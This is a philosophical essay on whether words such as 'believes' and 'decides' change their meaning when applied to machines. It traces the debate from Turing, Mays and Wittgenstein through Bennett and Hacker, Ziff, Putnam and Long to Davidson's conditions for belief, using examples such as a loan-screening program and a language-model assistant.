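# Can machines have beliefs or make decisions? The objection that the words change their meaning

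## The objection and its premises

People often describe machines with the words they use for one another's minds. They say that a chess program "thinks" before it moves, a spam filter "decides" that a message is junk, or a chatbot "believes" that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1940s about what such sentences mean when people assert them seriously. According to the change-of-subject objection, a mental word applied to a machine no longer expresses its usual concept, so the sentence is about something else. On this view, someone who says that a program believes something may be right about how the program works, but does not mean what he means when he says that his neighbour believes something.

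Suppose a bank uses a program to screen loan applications. The program computes an applicant's probability of default from their income, debts and repayment record, and issues a refusal if the probability is above the bank's limit of 0.25. For one applicant the probability is 0.31, so the program issues a refusal. When the applicant complains, an employee explains that the program "believed the applicant would default and decided to refuse".

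If a human loan officer had handled the file, "she believed he would default" would imply that she took this to be true and could be wrong. A payslip she had overlooked would give her a reason to change her mind. Her belief would also affect other things she did, such as whether to lend him her own money. "She decided to refuse" adds that she could have granted the loan, that she had reasons for refusing, and that the applicant may ask her for those reasons and blame her if they are bad. The employee perhaps means some of this when describing the program, since the figure of 0.31 can be badly off and a corrected income would change it. But the program has no money of its own to lend, and nobody blames it.

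A word is a string of sounds or letters. A concept is what the word expresses, which is roughly a competent speaker's knowledge of when to apply the word and what follows from applying it. One word can express two concepts, as "bank" does for rivers and for money. The extension of a concept is the set of things that fall under it. The extension often changes while the concept stays the same, as when the birth of a kitten enlarges the extension of "cat". So the fact that people now say "believes" of new things does not show that they have a new concept. They may be applying the old one to new cases, which is literal extension.

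Believing, like hoping, wanting and intending, is a propositional attitude, a state whose content can be put in a that-clause. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the example of a person who believes that there is a hospital and also hopes that there is one because he needs medical attention. These are different attitudes to the same proposition. A language model is a neural network that engineers train only to predict text. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, adopts this definition and reserves "large" for models with very large amounts of training data. He also distinguishes the model from the system around it, such as ChatGPT. The bank's program need not be a language model.

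### The argument

The objection has four steps.

1. Mental words mean what they do partly through conceptual connections, that is, links with other concepts (evidence, error, action, reasons, responsibility) that belong to what the words mean.
2. When people apply these words to machines, too many of the connections lapse.
3. A word that has lost that many connections expresses another concept.
4. So a person who says "the machine believes" does not say of the machine what we say of people.

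Beran (2014), in *Wittgensteinian Perspectives on the Turing Test*, gives an example that supports premise 1. We readily say that parrots speak, but we don't say that they tell stories, even when a gifted bird's sentences sometimes seem to follow on from one another. If we call a creature a storyteller, we allow that one could ask it to sum up the plot, continue after a break, or retell an episode in more detail, and it makes no sense to expect any of this of a parrot. Applying one term entails applying others. Beran adds that human speech includes these abilities, so once we notice that the parrot lacks them, we become less sure that "speaks" applies to it.

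The parrot example doesn't settle which links belong to the meaning. Until recently, everything that people credited with beliefs also had a body, parents and a need for food, but these seem to be facts about the usual believers and not part of what "belief" means. Beran, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, recalls that human flight was once an absurd idea, because only birds, angels and the like could fly. Aeroplanes changed that, though Beran credits new ways of thinking as well as technology. "She flew to Lisbon" still seems to be about flight, so being a bird or an angel was presumably never part of the concept. A defender of the objection has to show that openness to evidence, or being answerable for what one does, is part of the meaning in a way that being a bird or an angel was not.

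Premise 2 is partly a claim about machines, so it may be true of one machine and false of another. The bank's lending program produces one number in answer to one question. A language model can give reasons when a user asks for them and withdraw a statement when corrected. Whether this amounts to keeping the connections is disputed, and examining the bank's program can't settle it.

The third premise is the hardest to defend. One lapsed connection is not enough to change a concept. A jealous man who dismisses every proof of his wife's fidelity still believes that she is deceiving him, although evidence no longer affects his belief. Unless we know how many connections must lapse, and whether some count for more than others, "too many" in premise 2 and "that many" in premise 3 have no definite sense. There is also a rival account of how words keep their subject. Beran points out that people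 knew well enough what they meant by "consumption" long before medicine renamed the disease tuberculosis and studied its inner workings. Much of what they believed about it could turn out to be false, and those beliefs would still have been about consumption. If "belief" names a state in the same way, a speaker could give up many of its supposed connections and still be talking about belief. But Beran doubts that the cases are alike, since we have no equally clear idea of what it would be for a machine to think.

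### Nonsense, false, or about another matter

Critics of the employee's sentence can mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another.

They may mean that the employee's sentence is nonsense. In that case the employee has made no statement, and the denial, "the program did not believe that he would default", is nonsense as well. Wittgenstein compared "a machine thinks" to asking whether the number 3 has a colour.

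They may mean that the employee's statement is false. In that case, "believed" has its ordinary sense and the program falls short of it. Someone who holds this is not accusing the employee of changing the subject, because the facts about the program contradict the statement only if the subject is the same.

Objectors may instead mean that the sentence is true but about something else. This is easiest to see where engineers have stipulated a technical meaning for "belief", with its own rules of inference. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) describes the belief networks of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. These are diagrams in which nodes stand for propositions or variables, arrows mark direct dependencies between them, and conditional probabilities give the strength of each dependency. If the bank's program were such a network, its "belief" that the applicant will default would be the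 probability at one node after the evidence about his income and debts had been entered. The employee's sentence could then be exactly true, but the applicant, hearing it in the ordinary sense, might still conclude that somebody had considered his case.

Step 4 of the argument best fits the third verdict. It also fits the first verdict if "believes" has lost its old concept and nobody has given it a new one. It does not establish the second verdict.

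The change-of-subject objection differs from two better-known ones. Some critics hold that machines lack consciousness and therefore cannot think or believe. Others appeal to John Searle's Chinese room (1980), a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions correctly by following rules for manipulating symbols. Searle concludes that symbol manipulation is not understanding. Both criticisms keep the usual concept and deny that the machine satisfies it. Beran observes that Searle takes the meaning of "thinking" as known and unproblematic. The change-of-subject objection concerns a prior question, whether people who say a machine understands and people who deny it are using the same concept. Consciousness is relevant to this objection only for those who count it among the connections that give mental words their meaning.

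### Turing, Jefferson and Mays

The dispute began in England with the first electronic computers. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) traces it to November 1946, when the physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* to object to the phrase "electronic brain". In his later book on calculating machines, Hartree warned that misunderstanding could follow when engineers apply "memory", "choice" and "judgment" to machines. In June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made the argument from consciousness in a lecture, *The mind of mechanical man*, refusing to grant that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". In the same lecture he also objected to the use of the word "think": "When we hear it said that wireless valves think, we may despair of language." (Valves were the glass tubes used as switches in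 early computers.)

That October the philosopher Dorothy Emmet brought the parties together at Manchester for a seminar on mind and the computing machine, focused on Alan Turing's claims for computers. According to *Manchester minds and MIT ones*, a young philosophy lecturer named Wolfe Mays attended.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define its terms. He wrote that if their meaning lay in common usage, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. He thought the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with one about an imitation game. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and must tell which is which. A machine then takes the place of one of them, and in a later version the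 contest is between a machine and a man. Turing asked whether any imaginable digital computers would do well at this game. The Spectator (1951) recommended the new question to its readers as less vague and less dependent on the meaning of a word in common use.

Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, thinks that Turing's paper "starts on an equivocation", because Turing announces an inquiry into whether machines can think and then considers whether they can do what thinkers do. Beran, more mildly, reads Turing as offering the game as a criterion, a ground for calling something a thinker, without claiming that thinking is the same thing as playing the game well. On this reading, Turing proposes a new test for an old concept and doesn't change the subject.

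Mays took a harsher view in *Can Machines Think?* (1952), which treats Turing's game as a definition. He wrote that this definition removes the difficulty but changes "thinking" so much that it has little in common with what we normally mean by the word. In his view, Turing and Jefferson "are in fact speaking two different languages", one of circuits and behaviour, the other of consciousness, free will and decision. Mays also noticed that Turing had redefined only "thinking". Turing still wrote of machines "making decisions", obeying orders and receiving punishments and rewards, and Mays complained that these words carried all their old associations. His complaint is a good use of premise 1. The bank can stipulate that "believes" means a score above 0.25, but "decided" and "refuse" have their everyday meanings in the same sentence, and a listener will interpret "believed" accordingly.

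Mays's other argument is weaker. He cites the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines a machine as a combination of moving parts "as contrasted with a being having life, consciousness and will". He concludes that "Machines can think" puzzles us because we have already defined machines as things without thought. If so, the sentence is a contradiction and therefore false. But the definition only settles what we call a device, not whether it can think. If a device did think, we would have to stop calling it a machine. Mays says something close to this himself when he writes that a device that could perform human functions would no longer be a machine in the present sense of the word, and that we might even consider calling it a new type of organism. The definition is also dated. According to research summarised in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, people now expect machines to plan and act,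 and resist only the idea that machines have feelings.

Mays's paper contains all three verdicts, which cannot all be right about the same sentence in the same sense. If the dictionary argument is right, "machines think" is false by definition. If Turing altered the word, as Mays charges, the sentence is perhaps true, but about something else. In a third passage, Mays writes that it "does not make sense" to talk of machines being friendly or making mistakes.

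### Whether a prediction about usage answers the question

Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. He also predicted that by about the year 2000 the use of words and educated opinion would have changed enough for people to speak of thinking machines without being contradicted. Computers reached the predicted level of play later than he expected. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports a 2025 experiment in which people who had conversed for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the program as the human 73 percent of the time. Rapaport thinks that the use of words has changed but educated opinion has not yet followed.

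Mays denied that Turing's second forecast was relevant. If the question were about the state of English in A.D. 2000, he wrote, "there would be no problem at all for us". He had a point, since usage could shift because people found out something about machines or because they began to use "think" more loosely. The forecast would come true either way, but only a discovery would answer what people were asking in 1950. If the word had only become looser, the old question would remain and would be harder to state. Turing could hardly disagree, because he had ruled out a Gallup poll as a way of answering the question, and a poll in 2000 would be no better than one in 1950. He offered the forecast as a conjecture and did not argue from it. The objection to polls also counts against Mays, who admitted that he consulted the dictionary because he could not conduct a survey.

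Others have argued from how people use words to what is true of machines. In a 2025 New York Times column, *A.I. Is on Its Way to Something Even More Remarkable Than Intelligence*, Montero quotes Turing's forecast, declares that we have reached that point, and concludes that artificial intelligence is as much a form of intelligence as digital photography is a form of photography. The comparison assumes what is in dispute. A digital camera does what people wanted film cameras for, and nobody doubts that its pictures are pictures. Usage can also shift the other way. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people raise the standard for intelligence each time a program meets it. If usage decided whether a program was intelligent, a program could stop being intelligent without any change in the program itself.

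Some questions depend only on how we define a word. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra likened asking whether computers can think to asking whether submarines can swim, and Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine* answers that whether submarines swim depends on how we define swimming. Everyone knows how a submarine moves, so the only dispute is over what "swim" means. In the dispute over machine belief, the parties do not agree on which facts would count as evidence that a machine has beliefs.

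In a letter of about June 1951 that Gonçalves prints, Turing predicted that a thinking machine would not be a man but "another species of the thinking genus". The word "computer" had already been extended from people to machines. Rapaport notes that in Turing's 1936 paper it referred only to people, and that by 1950 Turing was distinguishing human computers from digital ones. The wider use was easy to justify because the machines carried out, by fixed rules, the same operations that human clerks had carried out with pencil and paper. To justify extending "thinks" or "believes" in a similar way, one would have to say what humans and machines have in common.

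## Why mental words are said to apply only to living beings

Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge, held that mental words make sense only when applied to things that behave like us. In §281 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), an imagined critic accuses him of holding that there is no pain without pain-behaviour. He replies that one can say "it sees", "it is deaf" or "it is conscious" only of a living human being and of what "resembles (behaves like) a living human being". This is weaker than the view the critic suspects him of, because it allows that a man can be in pain and hide it. It is false but makes sense to say that a blind man sees, whereas it makes no sense to say that a stone sees or is blind.

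In §284 Wittgenstein asks his reader to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, and remarks that one might as well ascribe them to a number. With a wriggling fly the difficulty vanishes, and pain "seems able to get a foothold". In §359 he asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and observes that the human body comes as close as possible to being such a machine. In §360 he denies that "a machine surely cannot think" is an empirical statement, because we say that something thinks only if it is a human being or like one. He adds that we also say it of dolls, and no doubt of ghosts. As Long (2010) notes in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, Wittgenstein never says what counts as being like a human being. These remarks do not mention belief or decision, but his followers extended them to those words and so arrived at the most radical version of the objection, on which "the machine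 believes" is nonsense.

### Criteria and symptoms

Wittgenstein distinguished criteria from symptoms. A criterion is behaviour or a circumstance that, by the meaning of a word, counts as a reason to apply it, though further facts can defeat that reason. A symptom is something that experience has shown to accompany the state the word describes. Suppose a woman says that the bridge is closed and drives the long way round. Her words and her detour are criteria for saying that she believes it is closed. Someone who couldn't see why they were any reason to credit her with the belief would not know what "believes" means, even though she may be lying to her passenger and taking the long road for the view. If a scanner showed a certain pattern of brain activity in most people who had such a belief, the pattern would be a symptom, and people can understand "believes" without knowing about the pattern.

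The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the Oxford philosopher Peter Hacker, a commentator on Wittgenstein, argue in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006) that symptoms depend on criteria. To discover that a brain pattern goes with believing, researchers must first identify the believers by what people say and do. Bennett and Hacker claim that it makes sense to ascribe a mental attribute to a being only if it makes sense to describe that being as behaving in a way that exhibits the attribute. On their view, we cannot intelligibly ascribe thought to an oyster, because there is no such thing as an oyster behaving thoughtfully. They deny that they are behaviourists, because they hold that believing something does not consist in behaving in a certain way and that one can believe it without showing it.

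This account makes the first premise of the change-of-subject objection specific. It treats the links between believing and what believers say and do as conceptual, or part of what "believes" means. It treats having a brain as a collateral fact, true of all the usual believers but not part of the word's meaning. This makes it harder to exclude machines because of what they are made of.

### Hacker on computers

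Hacker had already discussed artificial intelligence in *Men, minds and machines* (1990). Researchers in the field insisted that they were building machines that think, recognise things and make decisions. Hacker puts the verbs in inverted commas when he writes that chess machines "beat" masters and that computers "calculate". He says that machines do have purposes, but only those their designers meant them to fulfil.

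The argument is clearest in the reply that he and Bennett wrote in 2006 to Searle and to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They argue that to calculate, in the literal sense, one must grasp a wide range of concepts, know and follow many rules, and understand various operations. A slide rule gives the right result without doing any of this. It has two scales on which the distance of each number from the 1 is proportional to its logarithm. To multiply 2 by 3, the user sets the 1 of one scale against the 2 of the other and reads off the number opposite the 3. The two lengths, log 2 (about 0.301) and log 3 (about 0.477), add up to 0.778, which is the logarithm of 6. According to Bennett and Hacker, neither the user nor the slide rule has literally calculated anything. They take a computer to be another device that people use to produce such results, and compare its storage to a filing cabinet,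 which holds information but remembers nothing. In their view, it is a manner of speaking to say that a computer is calculating or, if it is slow, thinking things over. They conclude that computers do not and cannot understand the operations.

The slide rule shows that a correct result doesn't prove that anyone calculated. It doesn't show that a device that produces results can do nothing more, so the claim that it cannot needs a separate argument. Bennett and Hacker's account of knowledge makes such an argument hard to find. They write that knowledge consists of abilities, that we ascribe an ability based on what its owner does, and that the grounds are more varied for more complex abilities. If that is right, whether a machine understands multiplication should depend on whether it can also explain a step, find the mistake in somebody else's sum, or choose a quicker method. A slide rule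 can do none of these things, but a language model now does them at least some of the time, and the comparison with slide rules and filing cabinets gives no reason why that should not count.

In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, Hauser (1993) challenges the first step of the argument. His calculator, Cal, seems to calculate, and calculating is surely thinking, so Cal seems to think, which most people would deny. Hacker would deny that Cal calculates, but Hauser objects that some of the standards that exclude Cal would also exclude us. Many adults divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, and we say that they calculate even if they can't explain why this works. A defender of Hacker can answer that these adults also halve recipes and check their change, and that such abilities make the step they can't explain a calculation. This reply excludes Cal because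 it lacks those other abilities, more than because it is a machine.

### Brains that believe, interpret and decide

Bennett and Hacker made a similar but longer case against neuroscientists in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the claims they attack include Francis Crick's that the brain believes things, Gerald Edelman's that it interprets them, and Antonio Damasio's that it makes decisions. Bennett and Hacker call the mistake of ascribing to a part of an animal what only the whole animal can have a mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part". Similarly, an aeroplane flies but its engines do not, although flying is a wholly mechanical process. They trace the principle to Aristotle, who thought it as odd to say that the soul is angry as to say that it weaves or builds.

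Some words apply to parts of an animal. A leg can hurt, and a stomach digests food. But Bennett and Hacker argue that "sees" and "believes" do not apply to the brain, because it cannot meet the behavioral criteria for using these words. An animal moves closer to see better or looks under the hedge, and its brain does neither. They argue that no experiment could show that the brain sees, because neuroscientists could discover only that certain brain states accompany certain states of the animal, which would make the brain states symptoms and not criteria. They therefore call "the brain decided" senseless rather than false, which the philosopher Carrie Figdor disputes. Bennett and Hacker also reject Dennett's proposal that parts of brains believe in a weaker sense.

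Bennett and Hacker give one example of how much meaning a mental word can lose. Noam Chomsky held that all human beings, even newborns, "cognize" the principles of a universal grammar. On their description, a person who cognizes something cannot say what it is and doesn't recognise it when told. He never learnt it, never forgets it and could not teach it. They add, "Apart from that, cognizing is just like knowing!" Chomsky at least warned readers that the subject may be new by choosing a rarer word than "know", which a neuroscientist who writes that the brain "knows" does not do.

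Bennett and Hacker say that the mereological fallacy does not extend to computers. A computer is not part of a creature that thinks, so they call it a different kind of mistake to say that a computer thinks. Their case against saying that brains think therefore supports the case against machines only through the shared appeal to criteria for using mental words, and a robot with legs and cameras can meet some of those criteria, for example by moving closer and looking under a hedge. People who ascribe beliefs to a language model instead of to the system around it do risk a similar mistake. If a travel assistant that looks up timetables and answers passengers had beliefs, the trained network inside it would be only a part of the system that had them.

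### Life as a condition

The American philosopher Paul Ziff argued in *The Feelings of Robots* (*Analysis*, January 1959) that only living creatures can literally have feelings, so robots, which are mechanisms and not organisms, cannot have them however they behave. Long reads this as a thesis about language. The phrase "feels tired" takes as its subject only expressions that refer to living things, so "the robot feels tired" is a contradiction. Ziff also held that robots may calculate but will not literally reason, and may take things but will not literally borrow them. Hacker, by contrast, denies that computers calculate. Ziff's other argument was that a robot's behaviour depends on how its maker chooses to program it. A maker could, for example, build a robot that acted tired after lifting a feather. We can therefore learn nothing about the robot's psychology from its behaviour, and at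 most something about the maker's.

J. J. C. Smart, an Australian philosopher who held that sensations are brain processes, argued against Ziff in *Professor Ziff on robots*, a two-page note in the April issue. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, returned to their exchange because Ziff's argument does not depend on any particular technology. If "the robot feels tired" is a contradiction, no improvement in robots will make it true.

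Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, denied that it is one. Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, reports an argument that Ziff had used in conversation. If something growing in my garden like a flower turns out to be made of gears and wheels, I call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. So structure settles whether something is alive, and nothing lifeless is conscious. Putnam answers that we naturally judge plants by structure because they do very little, but that with animals, and above all with people, we give much more weight to how their behaviour is organised. He imagines two androids with the same program and purpose, one made of soft, protoplasm-like stuff and the other of hardware. On Ziff's account we might have to call the soft one conscious and the hard one a mere machine. Putnam, like many other speakers of English, does not find that the word "alive" requires this. He also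 argues that nobody can imagine a married bachelor, whereas readers of science fiction easily imagine thinking robots. This second argument is weaker because, as Long says in another connection, imagining or pretending that a lifeless thing is conscious does not yet amount to conceiving of it coherently.

Long defends Ziff's conclusion, but he tries to explain why life should matter. He argues that we see a fly as trying to get free because we know something of what flies seek and avoid. If a beetle on the table turns out to be a toy with a watch battery, its movements no longer give us any reason to think it has a mind. When a robot on an assembly line keeps failing to weld a joint, the frustrated intentions are those of the people who run the line. Long calls the behaviour of living creatures that act from their own needs and interests "animate behaviour", and he holds that only this justifies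 us in ascribing mental states literally. On his view, a perfect android would resemble an actor who displays anguish without feeling any.

Long's chief opponent is William Lycan, who describes an android called Harry in the National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009). Anyone would take Harry for an ordinary person. Engineers gave him his purposes, but Lycan thinks they are still purposes, and that Harry will depend less and less on the original program as he gains experience. Lycan also describes Hubert, a human body that scientists assemble from synthetic cells, and Henrietta, a woman whose nerve cells surgeons replace with microchips, a few at a time, while she goes on talking as before. Long accepts that Hubert has a mind, because Hubert is a living organism however he began. Long grants that Henrietta might keep her mind as long as the rest of her body stayed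 alive. But he thinks that once nothing organic remained, the replica would only be repeating outdated information about her motives and feelings. That is hard to accept, because nothing she said or did would show the change.

Even if Long is right about hunger and fear, his argument is weaker for belief, because his examples mostly concern wanting and caring. Lycan observes that some philosophers readily grant Harry beliefs, or something like them, because he stores and uses information about his surroundings, but are more reluctant to grant him desires, and still more reluctant to grant him hopes. To extend his argument to belief, Long needs the further premise that nothing can believe unless it also cares about something. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg came close to this premise when he criticised ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking key words out of the client's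 sentences. He thought its main defect was that it could not care, and that its failure to understand was secondary. But Rosenberg also thought that later machines might have interests of their own, so he did not require them to be alive.

Long does allow that people can speak of machines in a derived sense. Wittgenstein said that "pain" has a secondary use when children apply it to dolls, and Long explains that it is then appropriate to pretend to give the doll an aspirin, but not to really give it one. Talk of robots "thinking" could be secondary in the same way. Roboticists have also given such words a technical sense. A group at Utrecht University defined a robot's "hope" as its believing, on the basis of sensory data, that plan A will achieve goal B. The robot "fears" when it hopes to reach B by plan A but believes that B will not be achieved. Mehdi Dastani, a member of the group, said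 that they don't really believe computers can have emotions. As Long gives the definitions, "hope" and "fear" are in inverted commas but "believing" is not, although the robot's believing needs a definition just as much.

### Putnam's robots

Putnam imagines a community of robots that speak English but don't know how they originated or what is inside them. When a robot sees something red, it goes into a certain internal state and calls the thing "red". If it later infers from experience that something it called red was not red, it says that the thing only looked red. After centuries of science, the robots discover that whenever something looks red to one of them, a switching circuit inside it, flip-flop 72, is on. Their philosophers dispute whether "it looks red" and "flip-flop 72 is on" describe the same state. A robot can say that something looks red without giving reasons, but it needs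 theory and evidence to say that flip-flop 72 is on. The words have the same logical relations in the robots' English as in ours, so the robots have their own version of the mind-body problem.

It doesn't follow that the robots see or think, and Putnam keeps the mental words in "raised-eyebrow quotes" while he considers whether the quotes are needed. He takes the case most favourable to the robots, in which one of them, Oscar, is psychologically isomorphic to a human being. This means that the simplest and most revealing account of both uses the same psychological states and laws. Similar behaviour isn't enough for this, and it isn't required either, because two people can obey the same laws and behave differently. Putnam then asks whether Oscar is conscious, using "conscious" to stand for having feelings, thoughts, attitudes and character traits, so his question covers belief too. He finds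 that we would break no rule of English by either saying or denying that Oscar is thinking about Vienna.

The robots then build machines of their own, which Putnam calls ROBOTS in capitals. A robot philosopher may wonder whether ROBOTS really have sensations, and conclude that no one can ever know. But this philosopher is not missing any fact, because it already knows how a ROBOT is built and which psychological laws it obeys. Putnam thinks we are in the same position with Oscar. The question of whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery", and we must decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community. If we do, we can find out whether a particular robot is conscious in the ways we use with one another, but if we refuse, nothing will count as its being conscious. Until we decide, the statement that a robot is conscious has no truth value.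 Putnam would rather extend the concept to robots, because discriminating by the softness or hardness of a body seems to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

If Putnam is right, the established meaning of "believer" doesn't settle whether Oscar is one, so calling Oscar a believer doesn't abandon that meaning. The objection then fails for Oscar, but so does the reply that we are merely applying the old concept to a new instance. Both conclusions depend on the isomorphism between Oscar and human beings. Nobody has shown that any existing machine obeys the psychological laws that human beings obey. Where a machine differs from us, we can discover the differences, and they may be reasons for deciding one way or the other.

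"Decision" may also be the wrong word for what would happen. Rogers Albritton, who commented on Putnam's paper at a symposium, thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote". Albritton recalled Wittgenstein's remark that my attitude towards another person is an attitude towards a soul, not the opinion that he has one. He did not doubt that we might "helplessly" accept a robot that talked incessantly. People would then already be treating the machine as one of themselves, without having considered whether they should.

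### What "behaves like a human being" excludes

In §281 the word "living" describes the human being with whom we compare a thing, not the thing itself. Wittgenstein did not write that only living beings see and are conscious, though he could have. He also thought the human body was as close as possible to being a machine of the relevant kind, so he can hardly have meant that being a mechanism is enough to exclude a thing. One passage does support Long. In the *Blue Book*, notes that he dictated to students in the 1930s, Wittgenstein contrasts "a machine thinks" with an older question, whether a machine could liquefy a gas. Engineers could answer the older question by building the machine, whereas "a machine thinks" "seems somehow nonsensical". But "seems somehow" is cautious, and the machines known at the time behaved very little like people.

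Mays suggested saying "artifice" instead of "machine", which has "overtones of clanging metal", because machines that perform logical operations are so different from steam-engines and looms. A loom fails Wittgenstein's condition because of what it does. So does the bank's lending program, since nothing it does would count as doubting or changing its mind. We can't infer from either case whether an artefact that behaves differently would also fail.

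Oswald Hanfling, another commentator on Wittgenstein, accepted the consequence. He wrote that artefacts that behaved just as we do would take part in our talk of thought and sensation, and would express resentment if we questioned whether they really felt pain. He imagines a respected colleague, Edward, who reveals after years that he is artificial. Hanfling thinks we would not take back what we had said about Edward's feelings. Long replies that we might go on thinking Edward conscious only because we were not yet convinced that he was lifeless, and that we might well take some of it back if Edward showed how easily he could be taken apart. Long's reply assumes that behaviour counts only when the thing behaving is alive, a premise Wittgenstein did not state. Without that premise, the condition excludes the machines of 1950 and many later ones, but not every possible machine.

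A machine that talks meets part of the condition. An assistant built on a language model can state that a bridge is closed, answer questions about the closure, name the notice it relied on and withdraw the statement when a user shows it a newer notice. In a person, each of these would be a criterion for belief. A person who merely cognized the closure, in Chomsky's sense, could do none of them. If the assistant has access to other software, it can also reroute a delivery. But it does not wince, peer at things or turn its head towards a noise, so it meets hardly any of the criteria for the words in §281, which are mainly for sensation and perception. Adding a camera would not be enough to change that. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) gives the example of a thermostat, which detects that the house is cooling, although no one supposes that it feels cold.

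Verbal criteria for belief are defeasible, and the most obvious thing that may defeat them here is that engineers trained the model to continue text as people would. An actor who announces on stage that the bridge is closed gives us no reason to think he believes it. But we can ask the actor afterwards what he really believes, and there is no comparable off-stage setting in which to ask a language model. Putnam considered a related argument, that a robot only plays back behaviour as a gramophone plays music, so when we laugh at its joke we are enjoying the programmer's wit. He answered that if a robot learns, its programmer has invented a system that can produce new jokes, not the joke itself. This answers the gramophone argument but leaves open whether what the robot says expresses a belief.

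Bennett and Hacker remark that we can use mental words only because behaviour is fairly regular. If smiles and scowls alternated for no apparent reason, or if people never did what they said they intended to do, we could no longer use these words. This raises a more serious difficulty for talking machines. Suppose the assistant writes that the bridge is closed and, a minute later, draws up a delivery plan that sends the lorry across it. If a driver did this, we would say that he had forgotten or had not meant what he said, and we would know how to find out which. With the assistant, we may not know what would settle the question. We can find out how often a machine's actions conflict with its words only by observing it, and the answer may differ from one machine to the next.

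## What the concept of belief is connected with

If a driver says that a bridge is closed and then crosses it, we are puzzled, because belief is connected with both speech and action. Belief has other connections too, and the objection depends on which of them are part of its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* starts by describing believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case or regarding it as true. Believing in this sense doesn't require reflection or imply doubt. For example, nearly everyone believes that they have a head, though few people have thought about it.

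### Six connections

Beliefs are true or false. If Anna believes that the shop closes at eight and it closes at seven, she is wrong, even if she never finds out. If she only wants it to stay open until eight, the early closing disappoints her but doesn't make her wrong. Something that has no beliefs cannot make this kind of mistake. In *Donald Davidson*, a teaching page about the American philosopher, Murphy gives the example of the hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it. A man who mistook a plant for a woman would have a false belief, but in Murphy's view the wasp has no belief at all and "just does what it does".

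Beliefs also respond to evidence. When Anna finds the shutters down at half past seven, she stops believing that the shop is open, though she can still wish it were. A belief may persist despite the evidence, as the jealous husband's does, but then we criticise him for it, whereas we don't criticise a farmer for still wanting rain after a dry forecast.

Beliefs guide action together with desires. A woman who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella if she also believes umbrellas keep the rain off and doesn't want to get wet. Her son has the same belief but likes getting wet, so he leaves the umbrella at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces an objection based on such cases to Roderick Chisholm, writing in 1957. We can't define belief purely in terms of outward behaviour, because nobody can list the actions that go with a belief without mentioning other beliefs and desires.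 Davidson called the belief and desire that together make sense of an action its "primary reason", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains.

Beliefs fit with other beliefs. Someone who believes that the shop is shut on Sundays, and that today is Sunday, will normally conclude that it is shut today. It is also hard to believe something that none of one's other beliefs support. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a man who telephoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet. The man asked whether rabbits are birds, and swore when the biologist said no. Dennett says the man might really have believed that they were, but we would want a good deal of explanation before accepting it. Presumably the man had seen a rabbit and knew that birds have feathers.

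People express their beliefs in sincere assertions. A man who believes that the keys are in the drawer will say so if someone asks where they are, as long as he understands the question, can speak and doesn't want to hide them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it. His silence needs an explanation, which in this case is fear.

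The last connection is with the believer's own standpoint. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining but I don't believe it", although both halves could be true. It may be raining while Anna, who hasn't looked outside, does not believe that it is. Her husband can say so ("It's raining but she doesn't believe it"), and tomorrow so can she ("It was raining but I didn't believe it"). The absurdity arises only when she speaks of her own present belief, because by asserting that it is raining she presents herself as believing it, and then she takes this back. Her husband can find out whether she believes it is raining by seeing whether she picks up the umbrella, but she answers the same question by looking at the sky. Wittgenstein observed that if there were a verb meaning "to believe falsely", nobody could sensibly use it in the first person of the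 present tense.

### Davidson on networks and surprise

Davidson turned two of these connections into conditions for having any beliefs at all. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he asked what makes an animal, or anything else, rational, and answered that it is having propositional attitudes, however confused, contradictory or mistaken. He declined to say whether dolphins or human embryos are rational, or whether the way computers come into existence is all that keeps them from being rational.

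Davidson's first claim is that beliefs come only in large, mostly rational networks. One of his reasons concerns what a belief is about. Suppose we say a child believes there is a tree in the garden. If she did not also believe that trees grow, have leaves or burn, or anything else of the kind, we would have no reason to say her belief was about a tree. She does not need any particular one of these beliefs, but Davidson thinks she needs many such beliefs.

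His other reason is that people can be irrational on particular occasions, but only against a background of beliefs that mostly make sense together. If a woman says that all her sisters are abroad, that Mary is her sister and that Mary is at home, we assume she has overlooked something. If she contradicted herself like this in almost every sentence, we would begin to doubt that she meant abroad by "abroad", and in the end we could not say what she believed about anything. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* quotes Davidson's remark that beliefs are "best understood in their role of rationalizing choices or preferences". A state that made nothing the person did or chose look reasonable would not count as a belief.

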